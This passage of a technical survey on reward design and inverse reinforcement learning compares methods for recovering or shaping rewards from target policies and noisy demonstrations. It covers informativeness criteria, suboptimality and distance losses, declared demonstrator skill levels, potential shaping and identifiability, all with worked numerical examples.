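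The main experiment tested how well each method could estimate the costs behind up to 100 simulated decisions and predict new ones. Each decision involved six yes-or-no variables, similar to a shopper choosing among six products on a budget. The incenter did about as well as two more elaborate methods that fit ellipsoidal cones, and clearly better than the other four, including one that accepted any costs consistent with the decisions. The incenter calculations took 98 seconds in total, compared with 915 and 1,345 for the ellipsoidal methods.

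Scroccaro and colleagues suggest that the three best methods did well because they choose costs in the interior of the cone. This is only indirect evidence for reward design, which has no true costs to recover, but the tolerance for error carries over. The faces of the cone depend on the transition probabilities, so a reward far from every face is more likely to keep working if the designer gets these probabilities slightly wrong.

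### Rewards that are easy to learn from

Even if the target is the only optimum, the agent may take a very long time to find it. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Devidze, 2024) describes a 7 × 7 grid divided into four rooms. The agent earns 10 for reaching the far corner and stepping right, and nothing for anything else. It has to reach the goal by chance before it learns anything, and Q-learning needed 20,570 episodes to reach 95% of the best expected reward.

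Devidze measures how informative a reward is by how soon it reveals that an action is wrong. Let Q_h(s,a) be the expected discounted reward from taking action a in state s and then following the target policy for h more steps. The h-step gap is

δ_h(s,a) = Q_h(s,π(s)) − Q_h(s,a).

With h = 0, this compares only the immediate rewards. As h grows, it approaches the long-run gap that determines whether the target is optimal.

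With the robot's L1 reward at a margin of 0.5, (0.5, 0, 2, 0), moving is better than staying by 0.5 in the long run when the robot is in the doorway, but staying earns 0.5 more immediately. The robot has to look at least one step ahead to see that moving is better. Under the 0 and −1 construction, the right action is better by 1 at every horizon, so the next reward shows whether an action was right.

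The informativeness criterion adds up, over several horizons and all wrong actions, how far each h-step gap falls short of the long-run gap under the original reward. The designer minimises this total shortfall under three constraints:

- Every policy that is optimal under the new reward must also be optimal under the original one. To ensure this, wrong actions must fall behind by at least a set amount in each state, which is the smallest long-run gap of any wrong action there under the original reward.
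- Apart from the goal, at most B states may have non-zero rewards, which keeps the reward easy to read and check.
- No single reward may exceed a fixed limit.

Once the designer has chosen the B states, this is a concave maximisation problem with linear constraints. Choosing the states is hard because there are many combinations. Devidze uses a greedy method that starts with the goal alone and repeatedly adds the state that improves the criterion most. Under some technical conditions, and with a small extra penalty on the size of the rewards, the greedy solution achieves a guaranteed fraction of the best possible improvement.

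In the four-room experiment, the agent made a random move 10% of the time, and the results are averages over 40 runs:

| Reward | States with non-zero rewards | Episodes to 75% of best | Episodes to 95% of best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 6,752 | 20,570 |
| Written by hand, five extra states | 6 | never | never |
| Optimized, same five extra states | 6 | 773 | 14,252 |
| Optimized, three extra states chosen greedily | 4 | 474 | 1,514 |
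| Optimized, five extra states chosen greedily | 6 | 280 | 822 |
| Optimized, all states allowed | 49 | 48 | 90 |
| Potential shaping with the optimal values | 49 | 5 | 15 |

The handwritten reward gave +1 for a right action and −1 for a wrong one in five states that seemed important, such as the doors between rooms. It made the wrong behaviour optimal, probably because the agent could return to these states and collect the +1 repeatedly. Optimizing the rewards in the same five states fixed the problem, but the agent still took a long time to perfect its behaviour. It learned much faster when the greedy method chose the states as well.

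Potential shaping adds the discounted change in a function of the state to the reward. It was the fastest method, but it needed rewards in every state. It also used the optimal values, so the designer had to solve the agent's problem first. The optimized rewards require the same knowledge. They are useful when somebody already knows the solution and wants a learner to reach it through rewards that people can understand, as in an educational game.

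The criterion is only a rough guide to learning speed. The last two rewards in the table both have a perfect score, but the agent needed six times as many episodes with one as with the other. Devidze also tested potential shaping based on the handwritten reward. It scored slightly worse than the reward with five greedily chosen states, but the agent needed only 146 episodes with it, compared with 822.

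In another environment, the agent moves along a line and must pick up a key at one end before going to the goal at the other. It failed to learn this from the original reward but succeeded with five extra rewarded states, chosen on a simplified map of the line. The optimization put a large reward on picking up the key, although nobody had marked that as a subgoal.

### Staying close or learning quickly

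Devidze contrasts methods that alter the reward as little as possible with methods that try to speed up learning. In the four-room grid, the two aims conflict completely. The original reward already makes the right behaviour optimal, so the smallest change is no change. With that reward, the agent needs 20,570 episodes to learn.

We can put a price on the conflict in the robot example. Suppose the designer wants moving to beat staying in the doorway by 0.5 in immediate reward as well as in long-run value. This requires b − a ≥ 0.5, and the smallest changes are:

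| Norm | Long-run margin only | Immediate margin too |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| L2 | 2.04 | 2.47 |
| L∞ | 1.25 | 1.75 |

The extra change is worthwhile if the robot has to learn by trial and error, but the immediate margin adds little if the robot knows where its actions lead and can therefore plan.

The designer can also change the reward as the agent learns. *Informativeness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning* (Devidze, Kamalaruban and Singla, 2024) proposes a criterion that depends on the agent's current policy. It favours rewards that single out the better actions in states that both the agent and the target policy visit often, which focuses the reward on mistakes the agent is actually making. The designer recomputes the reward at intervals, always keeping the target policy optimal.

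Devidze and colleagues tested this in versions of the same two environments. To keep the rewards readable, they limited the grid's reward to one number per action in each of ten regions, and used a small decision tree for the line. Agents learned faster than with the original reward or a fixed informative one. The advantage was larger when agents started with different flawed policies, which a single fixed reward can't address individually. But the designer has to observe the agent's policy throughout training, and the researchers warn that a changing reward could make learning unstable.

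## When the target behaviour is noisy or inconsistent

The methods so far start from an exact target behaviour, but often the designer can't write one down and has only recordings of people doing the task. *Inverse Optimization with Noisy Data* (Aswani, Shen and Siddiq, 2015) gives three reasons why recorded decisions may not look optimal: the measurements contain errors, people make mistakes, or the model of their decision problem is wrong.

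### Why exact constraints fail

Suppose a person steers the robot by remote control, trying to follow the target policy, but presses the wrong button one time in ten. With enough recordings, every action has a positive frequency in every state. Complementary slackness then requires the constraints for all four actions to hold with equality, so a reward fits the recordings exactly only if it makes all policies equally good.

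A smaller problem makes it easier to compare the remedies. An agent chooses a point (x1, x2) in the unit square to minimise θ1x1 + θ2x2, where the costs θ1 and θ2 can't be negative and must add up to 1. We observe the decisions (0, 0.1), (0.1, 0.2) and (0.05, 0.3). The last two lie inside the square, so under any non-zero θ the agent could do better by moving to a nearby point. Only θ = (0, 0) makes all three decisions optimal, but its costs don't add up to 1.

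The usual remedy is to replace the optimality constraints with a loss that measures how badly a candidate θ fits each observation, then choose the θ with the lowest average loss.

### Distance and suboptimality

The distance loss is the distance, usually squared, from an observation to the nearest decision that is optimal under θ. The suboptimality loss is how much worse the observation is, under θ, than the best decision. For the unit square, the averages are:

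| Costs θ | Optimal decisions | Squared distance | Suboptimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | the whole edge x1 = 0 | 0.004 | 0.05 |
| (0.8, 0.2) | only (0, 0) | 0.051 | 0.08 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | only (0, 0) | 0.051 | 0.125 |
| (0, 1) | the whole edge x2 = 0 | 0.047 | 0.2 |

Both losses select θ = (1, 0). Every point on one edge is equally good for an agent with these costs, so it might choose (0, 1), which is far from anything we observed.

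The distance loss has the better statistical guarantees. Aswani and colleagues call an estimate risk consistent if its predictions become as good as any the model allows as the data grow, and estimation consistent if it converges to the true parameters. They prove risk consistency for the distance loss when the objective is strictly convex, so that each situation has a single best decision, and the allowed set is closed and bounded with a non-empty interior. Estimation consistency also requires that different parameters lead to different decisions in situations that occur. If the objective isn't strictly convex, they prove only a weaker form of risk consistency. This is the case for reward design with r·**d**, because its objective is linear.

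However, Aswani and colleagues prove that minimising the distance loss is NP-hard, even though the forward problem is convex. The loss can also jump. In the table it rises from 0.004 to 0.051 as soon as θ2 becomes positive, because the optimal set shrinks from an edge to a corner. Aswani and colleagues smooth out the jumps by also accepting decisions within a small tolerance of the optimum. For a fixed θ the smoothed problem is convex, so one of their algorithms tries many values of θ and keeps the best. The robot has four parameters, and this method is practical for at most four or five.

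The suboptimality loss is much cheaper. For an MDP, with **d̄** as the average occupancy measure of the demonstrations, the designer minimises

(1−γ) μ0·v − r·**d̄**

subject to the same inequalities on v and r as before. This is a linear program whose size doesn't depend on the number of demonstrations. Chan and colleagues describe the general version of this saving: if every observation comes from the same linear forward problem, one set of dual variables is enough for all of them.

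The suboptimality loss can converge to the wrong answer when behaviour is noisy. Suppose a driver chooses between a fast toll road and a slow free road, and would pay up to 0.8 to avoid the delay. The toll varies uniformly between 0 and 1, and the driver picks the wrong road one time in ten, whatever the toll. With unlimited data, the suboptimality loss estimates the driver's limit as 0.74 instead of 0.8. Most of the driver's mistakes are taking the free road when the toll is below 0.8, and a lower estimate reduces the loss from these mistakes. The distance loss, which here counts wrong predictions, gives 0.8.

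### Residuals of the optimality conditions

Two other losses measure how far an observation is from satisfying a test of optimality. The first, which Chan and colleagues attribute to Keshavarz and colleagues (2011), sums the violations of the KKT conditions, namely the amount by which the gradients fail to cancel and the amount by which complementary slackness fails. If only the objective is unknown and it is convex in θ, minimising this loss is a convex problem.

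Bertsimas and colleagues (2015) use a variational inequality instead. At an optimal decision, no allowed direction lowers the objective at a steady rate, so the loss is the largest decrease that the slopes at x̂ predict:

max over allowed x of ∇f(x̂, θ)·(x̂ − x).

Chan and colleagues show that for linear problems this equals the suboptimality loss. Its generalisation bound means that, with high probability, the average loss on new observations exceeds the average on the N observed ones by at most a term that shrinks like 1/√N. A designer can therefore expect new demonstrations to be about as close to optimal under the fitted reward as the old ones. The bound doesn't guarantee that an agent maximising that reward will behave like the demonstrators.

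Aswani and colleagues prove that both residual methods are statistically inconsistent in general. Noise shifts the decision, but these methods measure error by the objective value or by constraint violation. Near a constraint, that measured error can differ greatly from the size of the shift.

### Ruling out trivial answers

Under the suboptimality loss, θ = 0 always fits perfectly, so the designer must exclude it with a normalisation. Requiring non-negative costs that add up to 1 keeps the problem linear. Requiring θ to have length 1 allows negative costs, but the set of such vectors isn't convex. Fixing the largest absolute cost at 1 also allows negative costs, and the problem can still be solved with linear programming. With n costs, the designer solves 2n linear programs, each fixing one cost at 1 or −1, and keeps the best solution.

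The normalisation can affect the estimate as much as the data do. In an example from Ahmadi and colleagues, the constraints are x1 ≥ 0 and x1 ≥ x2, and the observed decision is (0, 0). Any non-negative combination of the cost vectors (1, 0) and (1, −1) makes this decision optimal. If the costs must be non-negative and add up to 1, only (1, 0) remains, so the estimate is unique only because of the normalisation.

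An MDP needs a different normalisation, because constant rewards also make every policy optimal. One linear condition that excludes them is that the demonstrators' average return exceeds that of some poor baseline policy by 1.

The augmented suboptimality loss of Scroccaro and colleagues avoids the problem in another way. It is

max over allowed x of [ θ·(x̂ − x) + distance(x̂, x) ],

so an alternative has to be worse than the observation by at least its distance from it to incur no loss. At θ = 0 the first term vanishes and the loss is the distance to the furthest alternative, which makes the trivial answer expensive. The loss is convex in θ, and it is the price of violating a constraint in the softened incenter problem.

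If we measure distance in the unit square by the sum of the absolute differences, this loss selects (0.8, 0.2), where its average is 0.83, compared with 0.90 at (1, 0). Without normalisation, it selects (1, 0.8). Both cost vectors make (0, 0) the only optimum, so an agent with either would stay close to the observations.

Scroccaro and colleagues also consider observations that break the constraints of the forward problem, such as a delivery driver who visits a customer twice when the model allows only one visit. Such observations can make the loss negative, so they suggest counting negative losses as zero, which keeps the problem convex.

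### Outliers and instability

In the unit square, the suboptimality loss selects the cost vector (1, 0) if the average of x1 is lower than the average of x2, and (0, 1) if it is higher. A single unusual observation can therefore reverse the estimate. For example, adding a fourth decision at (0.9, 0) changes the averages to 0.26 and 0.15, which switches the estimate from (1, 0) to (0, 1). The distance loss can be unstable too. Chan and colleagues explain that, when all observations come from one linear problem, some best-fitting cost vector is always perpendicular to one of the constraints, so the estimate can jump between very different directions.

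One remedy, which Chan and colleagues credit to Shahmoradi and Lee (2021), is to minimise a quantile of the losses instead of their average. The θ that keeps three of the four suboptimality losses as low as possible is again (1, 0). Three of its losses are at most 0.1, and the large loss on the unusual observation doesn't matter. But choosing which observations to ignore adds a yes-or-no variable for each one and makes the problem NP-hard. The designer also has to choose the quantile. Ignoring a quarter of the data is reasonable if those demonstrations are mistakes, but harmful if they show how to handle a rare situation.

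Esfahani and colleagues (2018) instead look for a θ that does well on every data set close to the observed one. They measure closeness by the Wasserstein distance, the average distance the observations would have to move to turn one data set into the other. For the original three decisions in the unit square, allowing an average movement of ε adds at most ε times the length of θ to the suboptimality loss. This favours a θ that spreads its weight over both coordinates, since (0.5, 0.5) is shorter than (1, 0). With ε = 0.2, the estimate is about (0.81, 0.19), which again makes (0, 0) the only optimum. With ε below 0.15, the estimate stays at (1, 0).

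Chan and colleagues report that this approach works with any of the losses and gives an upper bound on the true risk that holds with high probability. For linear problems with the suboptimality loss, it leads to a large conic program, which is a type of convex problem. It is NP-hard for many other forward problems.

### Fitting one decision to many observations

If all the observations are attempts at the same decision, we can estimate that decision first. The pooled inverse optimization of Ahmadi and colleagues finds a single point z that is optimal under some allowed θ and minimises the total loss between z and the observations. It then returns every θ that makes z optimal. The older formulation fits a separate optimum to each observation, so the problem grows with the number of observations.

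With the squared loss, only the average of the observations matters. In the unit square example, the average (0.05, 0.2) lies inside the square, and the nearest point that some allowed θ makes optimal is (0, 0.2). Only the costs (1, 0) make this point optimal, so all points on the left edge still tie.

Because randomly drawn costs almost never produce ties, Ahmadi and colleagues add a second step that rounds the estimate to a nearby corner. Rounding (0, 0.2) gives (0, 0), which is optimal under every θ ≥ 0. The method then returns this whole cone of θ, and the designer can pick one from its interior.

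The method also includes a test of whether the rounding fits the data. With K observations, the total loss may rise by at most log K times the average loss of the best unconstrained fit. Here it rises by 0.12 and the limit is about 0.009, so the test rejects the corner and keeps (0, 0.2). This is sensible under the method's assumptions, because all three values of x2 are positive, and zero-mean noise around x2 = 0 should produce some negative ones.

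Under those assumptions, the expected distance between the estimated and true decisions is at most

2σ/√K,

where σ² is the expected squared length of the noise. If σ is 0.1, a hundred observations bring the bound down to 0.02. The probability that the rounding step finds the true corner tends to one as K grows.

The method is also fast. With 50 variables and 10,000 observations, it took a median of 8 milliseconds under the squared loss and 8 seconds under the absolute loss. The standard formulation with yes-or-no variables reached its ten-minute limit at 100 observations.

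For reward design, the most useful result in these tests is that a solver given the estimated costs chose a much less accurate decision than the fitted one. In problems with 10 variables, each between −10 and 10, the fitted decision had a median total absolute error of 1.5 with ten observations and 0.06 with 10,000. When Ahmadi and colleagues instead gave the estimated costs to a solver, its decision had a median error between 66 and 81. The costs made a whole face of the allowed set optimal, so the solver could return any corner of it. A designer who gives an agent such an estimate as its reward should expect the same from the agent.

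Rounding works well when there is enough data for the size of the problem. With the squared loss and 10 variables, it found the exact corner in 75% of problems with 10 observations and in all of them with 1,000. With at least 500 variables, it never found the exact corner, even with 1,000 observations. In a separate experiment with four to seven very noisy observations, it found the right corner in 11–15% of problems, and the test of fit accepted a wrong corner in 40–46%.

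The assumption of zero-mean noise is a problem for demonstrations. At a corner of the allowed set, such noise must sometimes produce observations outside the set. But a person steering the robot can only produce behaviour that some policy could produce, so every mistake moves the occupancy measure away from the corner and into the set. If the person errs one time in ten, the average over more recordings converges to behaviour that includes those errors, and Ahmadi and colleagues warn that the estimate then need not converge to the true decision. The designer can still round the data to a deterministic target, for example by taking the demonstrator's most frequent action in each state, and then apply the exact methods. This works if mistakes are rarer than correct actions in every state, but not if the demonstrator consistently chooses the wrong action in some state.

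### Demonstrators with declared levels of skill

If different demonstrators are good at different things, none of them may show the whole target behaviour. Kim and colleagues handle this by attaching a number ε_k to each demonstrator k, an upper limit on how far that demonstrator's return falls short of the best possible under the true reward. If demonstrator k has occupancy measure **d**_k, a reward r is feasible if there are values v that satisfy the usual inequalities and

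(1−γ) μ0·v − r·**d**_k ≤ ε_k for every demonstrator k.

Requiring rewards to be non-negative and sum to 1 fixes the scale on which the suboptimality levels are measured. The constraints are linear. Adding a demonstrator never enlarges the feasible set, and it shrinks the set exactly when some reward in it would put that demonstrator further from optimal than its declared level allows.

Kim and colleagues prove two theorems about how closely the remaining rewards match the rewards that make the truly optimal policy optimal. Each theorem bounds the gap between that policy's return and the best return under any remaining reward.

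The first theorem applies if a weighted average of the demonstrators comes close to optimal behaviour. If the average's occupancy measure differs from the optimal one by D in total, and the same weighted average of the declared levels is ε, the shortfall is at most D + ε. This is because no reward exceeds 1, so a difference of D in behaviour changes the return by at most D.

The second theorem doesn't need any demonstrator to be close to optimal. For every bad reward, meaning one under which the optimal policy falls short by more than δ, it requires a demonstrator k and a good reward, under which the optimal policy has no shortfall. Under the good reward, demonstrator k's shortfall, which equals the optimal policy's lead over it, must be within δ of its declared level ε_k. Under the bad reward, that lead must be larger. Demonstrator k's shortfall under the bad reward is then the optimal policy's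 shortfall, which is more than δ, plus the lead, which is more than ε_k − δ. The total exceeds ε_k, so the constraint excludes the bad reward. Once every bad reward is excluded, the optimal policy's shortfall is at most δ under any reward that remains.

Demonstrations of every correct action aren't enough to satisfy this condition. Suppose the agent spends half its time in each state of the environment where actions don't affect transitions. The true reward is 0.5 for action 1 in either state and 0 for action 2. One demonstrator follows π12 and another π21, so each takes the right action in one state, and together they demonstrate it in both. Each earns 0.25, while the optimal policy π11 earns 0.5, so the correct level for both is 0.25. But the opposite reward, which pays 0.5 for action 2 and 0 for action 1, also puts both demonstrators 0.25 below the best policy. The second theorem doesn't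 apply because π11 earns less than both demonstrators under the opposite reward.

Kim and colleagues choose among the remaining rewards by maximising the gap between the demonstrators' average return and that of a baseline policy that the designer knows or assumes to be much worse. In this example, using π22 as the baseline singles out the true reward. They also suggest adding constraints that require a margin against actions no demonstrator takes, or constraints based on known differences in performance between pairs of demonstrators. The second kind excludes constant rewards.

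### Comparison with maximum-entropy and ranking methods

Maximum-entropy IRL assumes that demonstrators act somewhat randomly but choose better actions more often, and it picks the reward that makes the recorded actions most likely. Kim and colleagues give an example with one state and two actions where this fails. One demonstrator nearly always takes the right action, and many others, all declared to be as bad as possible, always take the wrong one. With enough bad demonstrators, the most likely reward favours the wrong action. In the feasible-set method, the bad demonstrators' constraints exclude no rewards, so only the good demonstrator's constraint affects the result.

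Ranking methods fit a reward that gives higher scores to demonstrations people have ranked higher. In the counterexample to these methods, one demonstrator takes the best of three actions, two nearly always take the second, and one takes the third. The data contain only three comparisons, which place each of the first three demonstrators above the last, and the fitted reward goes entirely to the second action. This test is less fair, because the data don't rank the best demonstrator above the two middling ones, although the declared levels contain that information. Adding those two comparisons would move all the reward to the best action. More generally, declared levels have the advantage of still working when demonstrators are equally good at different things and so can't be ranked.

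Kim and colleagues tested their method against maximum entropy on a 20 × 20 grid with 20 portals that can shorten the way to a goal. Demonstrators use the portals they know and otherwise take the best route without portals. In the first case, demonstrator k knows k portals, so later ones are better. In the second, each knows a single, different portal. The table gives the shortfall of the truly optimal policy under the learned reward, averaged over 20 random maps:

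| Case | Method | 1 demonstrator | 20 demonstrators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increasing skill | Feasible set | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| Increasing skill | Maximum entropy | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| One portal each | Feasible set | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| One portal each | Maximum entropy | 0.564 | 0.550 |

The second case is more impressive because no demonstrator knew more than one portal. However, a constant reward would get a perfect score of 0 on this measure, so a low score doesn't prove that an agent would learn the right behaviour from the reward.

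The second experiment avoids this weakness. Kim and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, to score answers to arithmetic questions that require up to five calls to tools such as "add" and "divide". Each of five simulated demonstrators knew one tool and wrote "unknown" in place of the others. Kim and colleagues then tested how often the model scored a correct answer above one with a single wrong tool name. A constant reward would succeed half the time. The feasible-set method succeeded 63.7% of the time with one demonstrator and 75.2% with five. Maximum entropy averaged 32.3% because it learned to favour the demonstrators' frequent mistakes.

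The baseline in this experiment made the method's task much easier. It wrote "unknown" for every tool, so subtracting it from the demonstrations left exactly the calls that the demonstrators got right. With real demonstrators, the subtraction would not remove mistakes as cleanly.

### When the declared levels are wrong

Both theorems assume that the declared levels don't exclude any of the rewards the designer is trying to recover. Levels that are too low can violate this assumption by excluding the true reward. Levels that are too high satisfy it but weaken the result, because the excess adds directly to the bound in the first theorem and increases δ in the second.

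The example with π12 and π21 shows both effects. The correct levels are 0.25, and π22 is the baseline:

| Declared levels | What remains |
|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | Every reward. The baseline may select one that leaves the agent indifferent in one of the states. |
| 0.1 and 0.1 | The true reward is gone. The selected reward still favours π11, but one mistake costs 0.1 instead of 0.25. |
| 0 and 0 | Only rewards under which all policies tie. |
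| 0 for π12, 0.5 for π21 | Only rewards under which action 2, the wrong one, is at least as good as action 1 in s2. |

The solver won't report infeasibility in any of these cases, because a constant reward satisfies every constraint whatever the levels are. A designer can instead check the largest achievable gap over the baseline. In the example, this gap is 0.25 with the correct levels, 0.1 when both levels are 0.1, and 0 when both are 0.

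The last row of the table also shows a disadvantage compared with maximum entropy. When the method intersects the constraints, one bad demonstrator that the designer wrongly declares optimal can rule out every useful reward, however many good demonstrators there are. Maximum entropy uses a likelihood, in which that demonstrator would be only one of many influences on the result.

Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the levels may be unknown in practice. They suggest starting with generous levels and tightening them gradually, while monitoring performance on validation data and how badly the learned reward violates the constraints. They set every level to 0.1 in both experiments, so the results don't show how much error in the levels the method can tolerate.

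## What behaviour reveals about the reward

Even with unlimited demonstrations that contain no mistakes, we can't work out exactly which reward the demonstrator is pursuing, because many rewards lead to the same behaviour. How much this matters depends on what we want the reward for.

### Why more observations don't help

An agent that minimises θ1x1 + θ2x2 over the unit square chooses (0, 0) whenever both costs, θ1 and θ2, are positive. It does so under the costs (1, 1), (1, 5) and (80, 3), so we can infer from this choice only that neither cost is negative, however many times we observe it.

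Ahmadi and colleagues prove this for linear programs in general. The cost vectors that make a corner of the allowed set optimal form a cone with as many dimensions as there are costs. The cone depends only on the corner, so observing the same decision again does not shrink it. Relaxing the optimality conditions can only add cost vectors. The optimum is typically a single corner, since randomly drawn costs almost never produce ties. The data can therefore determine the decision exactly and still be consistent with a wide range of objectives.

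The robot has four deterministic policies, so observing which one it follows only narrows its reward to one of four cones. The target policy's cone covers about 28.5% of all possible reward directions.

Observations away from a corner can reveal more. In the heater example, a setting of 0.4 was enough to determine θ exactly.

### Values and gaps

In an MDP, we can describe precisely what the behaviour leaves open. Let k(s,a) again be an action's reduced cost, or gap, which is how far it falls short of the state's value. Every reward that makes the target policy optimal has the form

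r(s,a) = v(s) − γ Σ P(s′|s,a) v(s′) − k(s,a).

The values v can be any numbers. The gaps are zero for the target actions and can't be negative for the others. *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a version of this formula for processes with a fixed number of steps. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023), in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derive the same structure from the normal cone. In their derivation, the values form a subspace and the gaps form a cone of penalties on unused actions.

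With a margin of 0.5, the robot's L1 reward is (0.5, 0, 2, 0). Its values are 2 in the doorway and 4 in the dock, and its gaps are 0.5 for staying in the doorway and 3 for leaving the dock. These four numbers contain the same information as the four rewards. If we watch the robot follow the target policy, we learn only that the gaps aren't negative, and nothing about the values. With 20 states and 4 actions, we would learn only that 60 gaps aren't negative, and nothing about the 20 values.

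Multiplying every reward by the same positive number multiplies the values and gaps by that number, so we can't infer the scale of the reward from behaviour. A normalisation can fix the scale, but the gaps can still change relative to one another without changing the optimal policy, so we can't infer from optimal behaviour which mistake is worse. For example, if we keep the robot's values and swap its gaps, so that they are 3 in the doorway and 0.5 in the dock, the reward becomes (−2, 0, 2, 2.5). The same policy is optimal, but the second-best policy changes from staying in both states to moving in both.

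### Potential shaping

We can also change the values and leave the gaps alone. This adds v(s) − γ Σ P(s′|s,a) v(s′) to each reward, where v is now the change in the values. In matrix notation the addition is Mᵀv, where Mᵀ is the matrix M from the balance equations with its rows and columns swapped. The return of a policy with occupancy measure **d** becomes

(r + Mᵀv)·**d** = r·**d** + v·(M**d**) = r·**d** + (1−γ) v·μ0.

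The last step uses the balance equations M**d** = (1−γ)μ0, which hold for every policy. The addition therefore shifts every policy's return by the same amount, so the ranking of policies stays the same.

This is called potential shaping. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, credit it to Ng and colleagues (1999), who wrote the added term as γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where Φ is a function of the state called the potential. In the notation used here, Φ is −v.

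The robot has two free directions of this kind, one per state. For example, v = (−2, 0) adds (−1, −2, 0, 1) to the reward, which changes it from (0.5, 0, 2, 0) to (−0.5, −2, 2, 1):

| In s1 | In s2 | Return before | Return after |
|---|---|---|---|
| move | stay | 1.5 | 1 |
| stay | stay | 1.25 | 0.75 |
| stay | move | 0.375 | −0.125 |
| move | move | 0 | −0.5 |

Every return falls by 0.5, and the gaps are still 0.5 and 3.

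The additions also cancel along each path, except for a term that depends on the starting state. A robot that starts in the doorway and leaves immediately loses 2. If it waits for one step and then leaves, it loses 1 and then half of 2, for the same total of 2. A robot that starts in the dock loses nothing overall, whatever it does.

Used as a reward by itself, (−1, −2, 0, 1) gives all four policies a return of −0.5, so the robot is indifferent between them even though the reward's entries differ. Adding a constant to every reward is a special case, since v = (2, 2) adds 1 to each. This is harmless only if the task never ends. Skalse and colleagues require the potential to be zero in terminal states, where the agent can't earn anything more. If the robot's task ended when it reached the dock, an extra 1 for every step before that would encourage it to delay.

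Road networks have the same freedom. If we raise the cost of the road from A to B by 1 and lower the cost of the road from B to D by 1, no route changes in cost, because every route that enters B also leaves it. Chan and colleagues compare shaping with the freedom to rescale an objective in inverse optimization, and say that a normalisation often removes this freedom easily. A closer match to shaping is adding Gᵀy to the costs, where G is the matrix of the forward problem's equations. This changes the cost of every allowed solution by q·y, just as Mᵀv changes every policy's return by (1−γ)v·μ0.

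The two fields' terms correspond as follows:

| Operations research | Inverse reinforcement learning |
|---|---|
| Forward problem | Planning or reinforcement learning |
| Observed decision x̂ | Expert policy, or its occupancy measure |
| Cost vector θ | Reward r, with the opposite sign |
| Dual variables y | State values v |
| Slack, or reduced cost | Gap, or the advantage with the opposite sign |
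| Inverse-feasible set, or normal cone | Feasible reward set |
| Adding Gᵀy to the costs | Potential shaping |
| Trivial solution θ = 0 | Degenerate reward |

### Agents that randomise

A perfect maximiser never chooses an inferior action, even one that is only slightly worse, so its behaviour can't show how much worse the action is. An agent that sometimes chooses inferior actions can reveal more about these differences if it chooses worse actions less often.

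The standard model of such an agent adds a bonus for randomness to its objective. The bonus in each state is λ times the entropy of the agent's choice, −Σ π(a|s) log π(a|s), which is largest when all actions are equally likely. This is called entropy regularisation. The agent's best policy is then

π(a|s) = exp(−k(s,a)/λ),

where the state values now include the expected bonuses. The gaps are measured from these higher values, so even the best action has a positive gap. Turning the formula around gives k(s,a) = −λ log π(a|s). If we substitute this into the general form of the reward, we get the theorem of Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*:

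r(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ P(s′|s,a) v(s′).

For every choice of v, this gives exactly one reward that produces the policy π, and no other rewards produce it. The policy now determines the gaps but leaves the values free. Cao and colleagues explain this by counting. With n states and m actions, the reward has nm numbers. The probabilities in each state sum to one, so the policy supplies only n(m−1) independent numbers, which leaves n free.

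Suppose λ is 1, and the robot moves out of the doorway with probability 0.8 and stays in the dock with probability 0.9. The long-run value of moving out of the doorway must then exceed that of staying there by log(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39. In the dock, the long-run value of staying must exceed that of moving by log(0.9/0.1), or about 2.20. With v set to zero, the reward is (−1.61, −0.22, −0.11, −2.30), and any other compatible reward is a shaped version of it. Cao and colleagues point out that many maximum-entropy methods implicitly treat the values as constant, which amounts to assuming that the demonstrator doesn't look ahead.

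Complementary slackness requires each inequality to hold with equality wherever the occupancy measure is positive. As the probability of an action approaches zero, the entropy bonus for raising it slightly grows without limit. The agent therefore gives every action positive probability, and every constraint holds with equality. The actions can still differ in reward because the entropy bonus makes up for the differences, whereas for a perfect maximiser these equalities would mean that all the actions tie.

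Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that other bonuses don't necessarily have this effect. In their example, an agent has one state and two actions, worth 0 and 2. With an entropy bonus, it takes the better action 88% of the time. With a penalty equal to half the sum of the squared action probabilities, it always takes the better action. It would do the same whenever that action was worth at least 1 more than the other, so its behaviour again gives us only an inequality.

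Constraints on the agent can hide information too. In another of their examples, a safety rule allows the agent to take the better action at most 75% of the time. With the entropy bonus, the agent reaches this limit whenever the lead is at least log 3, or about 1.10. An observer who didn't know about the rule would estimate the lead at 1.10 instead of its true value of 2.

The formula also requires the right λ and γ. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that increasing the scale of the reward tends to make the agent less random. But doubling both the reward and λ leaves the behaviour unchanged, so we can't learn the scale unless we know λ. The discount factor γ causes a similar problem. In economic models of sequential choice, choice probabilities alone can't separate it from the payoffs, a result that *Semiparametric Identification of the Discount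 Factor and Payoff Function* (2025) attributes to Magnac and Thesmar (2002).

The model of the agent's mistakes also has to be right. If a person steering the robot presses the wrong button one time in ten in every state, the formula with λ = 1 puts the target action ahead by 2.20 in both states. But these mistakes don't depend on their consequences, so the 2.20 doesn't measure anything about the person's reward.

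Collecting more data doesn't determine the reward values uniquely. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) shows that all the shaped versions of a reward make the demonstrations equally likely, and uses a normalisation to pick one. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to more general state and action spaces. In those spaces, the data also doesn't determine the rewards for events that never happen under the agent's policy.

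One solution is to restrict the form of the reward. According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), a reward that depends only on the state is identified up to a constant if only constant potentials keep it in that form. The robot example meets this condition. A potential changes the robot's reward for staying in the doorway by 0.5v(s1) and its reward for moving by v(s1) − 0.5v(s2). For the reward to depend only on the state, these changes must be equal, which requires v(s1) = v(s2). But if the robot's true reward also depends on its actions, this restriction may single out the wrong reward.

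### What other kinds of data reveal

People can compare or score behaviour instead of demonstrating it. Skalse and colleagues compare the ambiguity about the reward that different sources of data leave, assuming unlimited data and a correct model of how people produce it. They consider the ambiguity harmless for a particular use if all rewards that produce the same data lead to the same result in that use.

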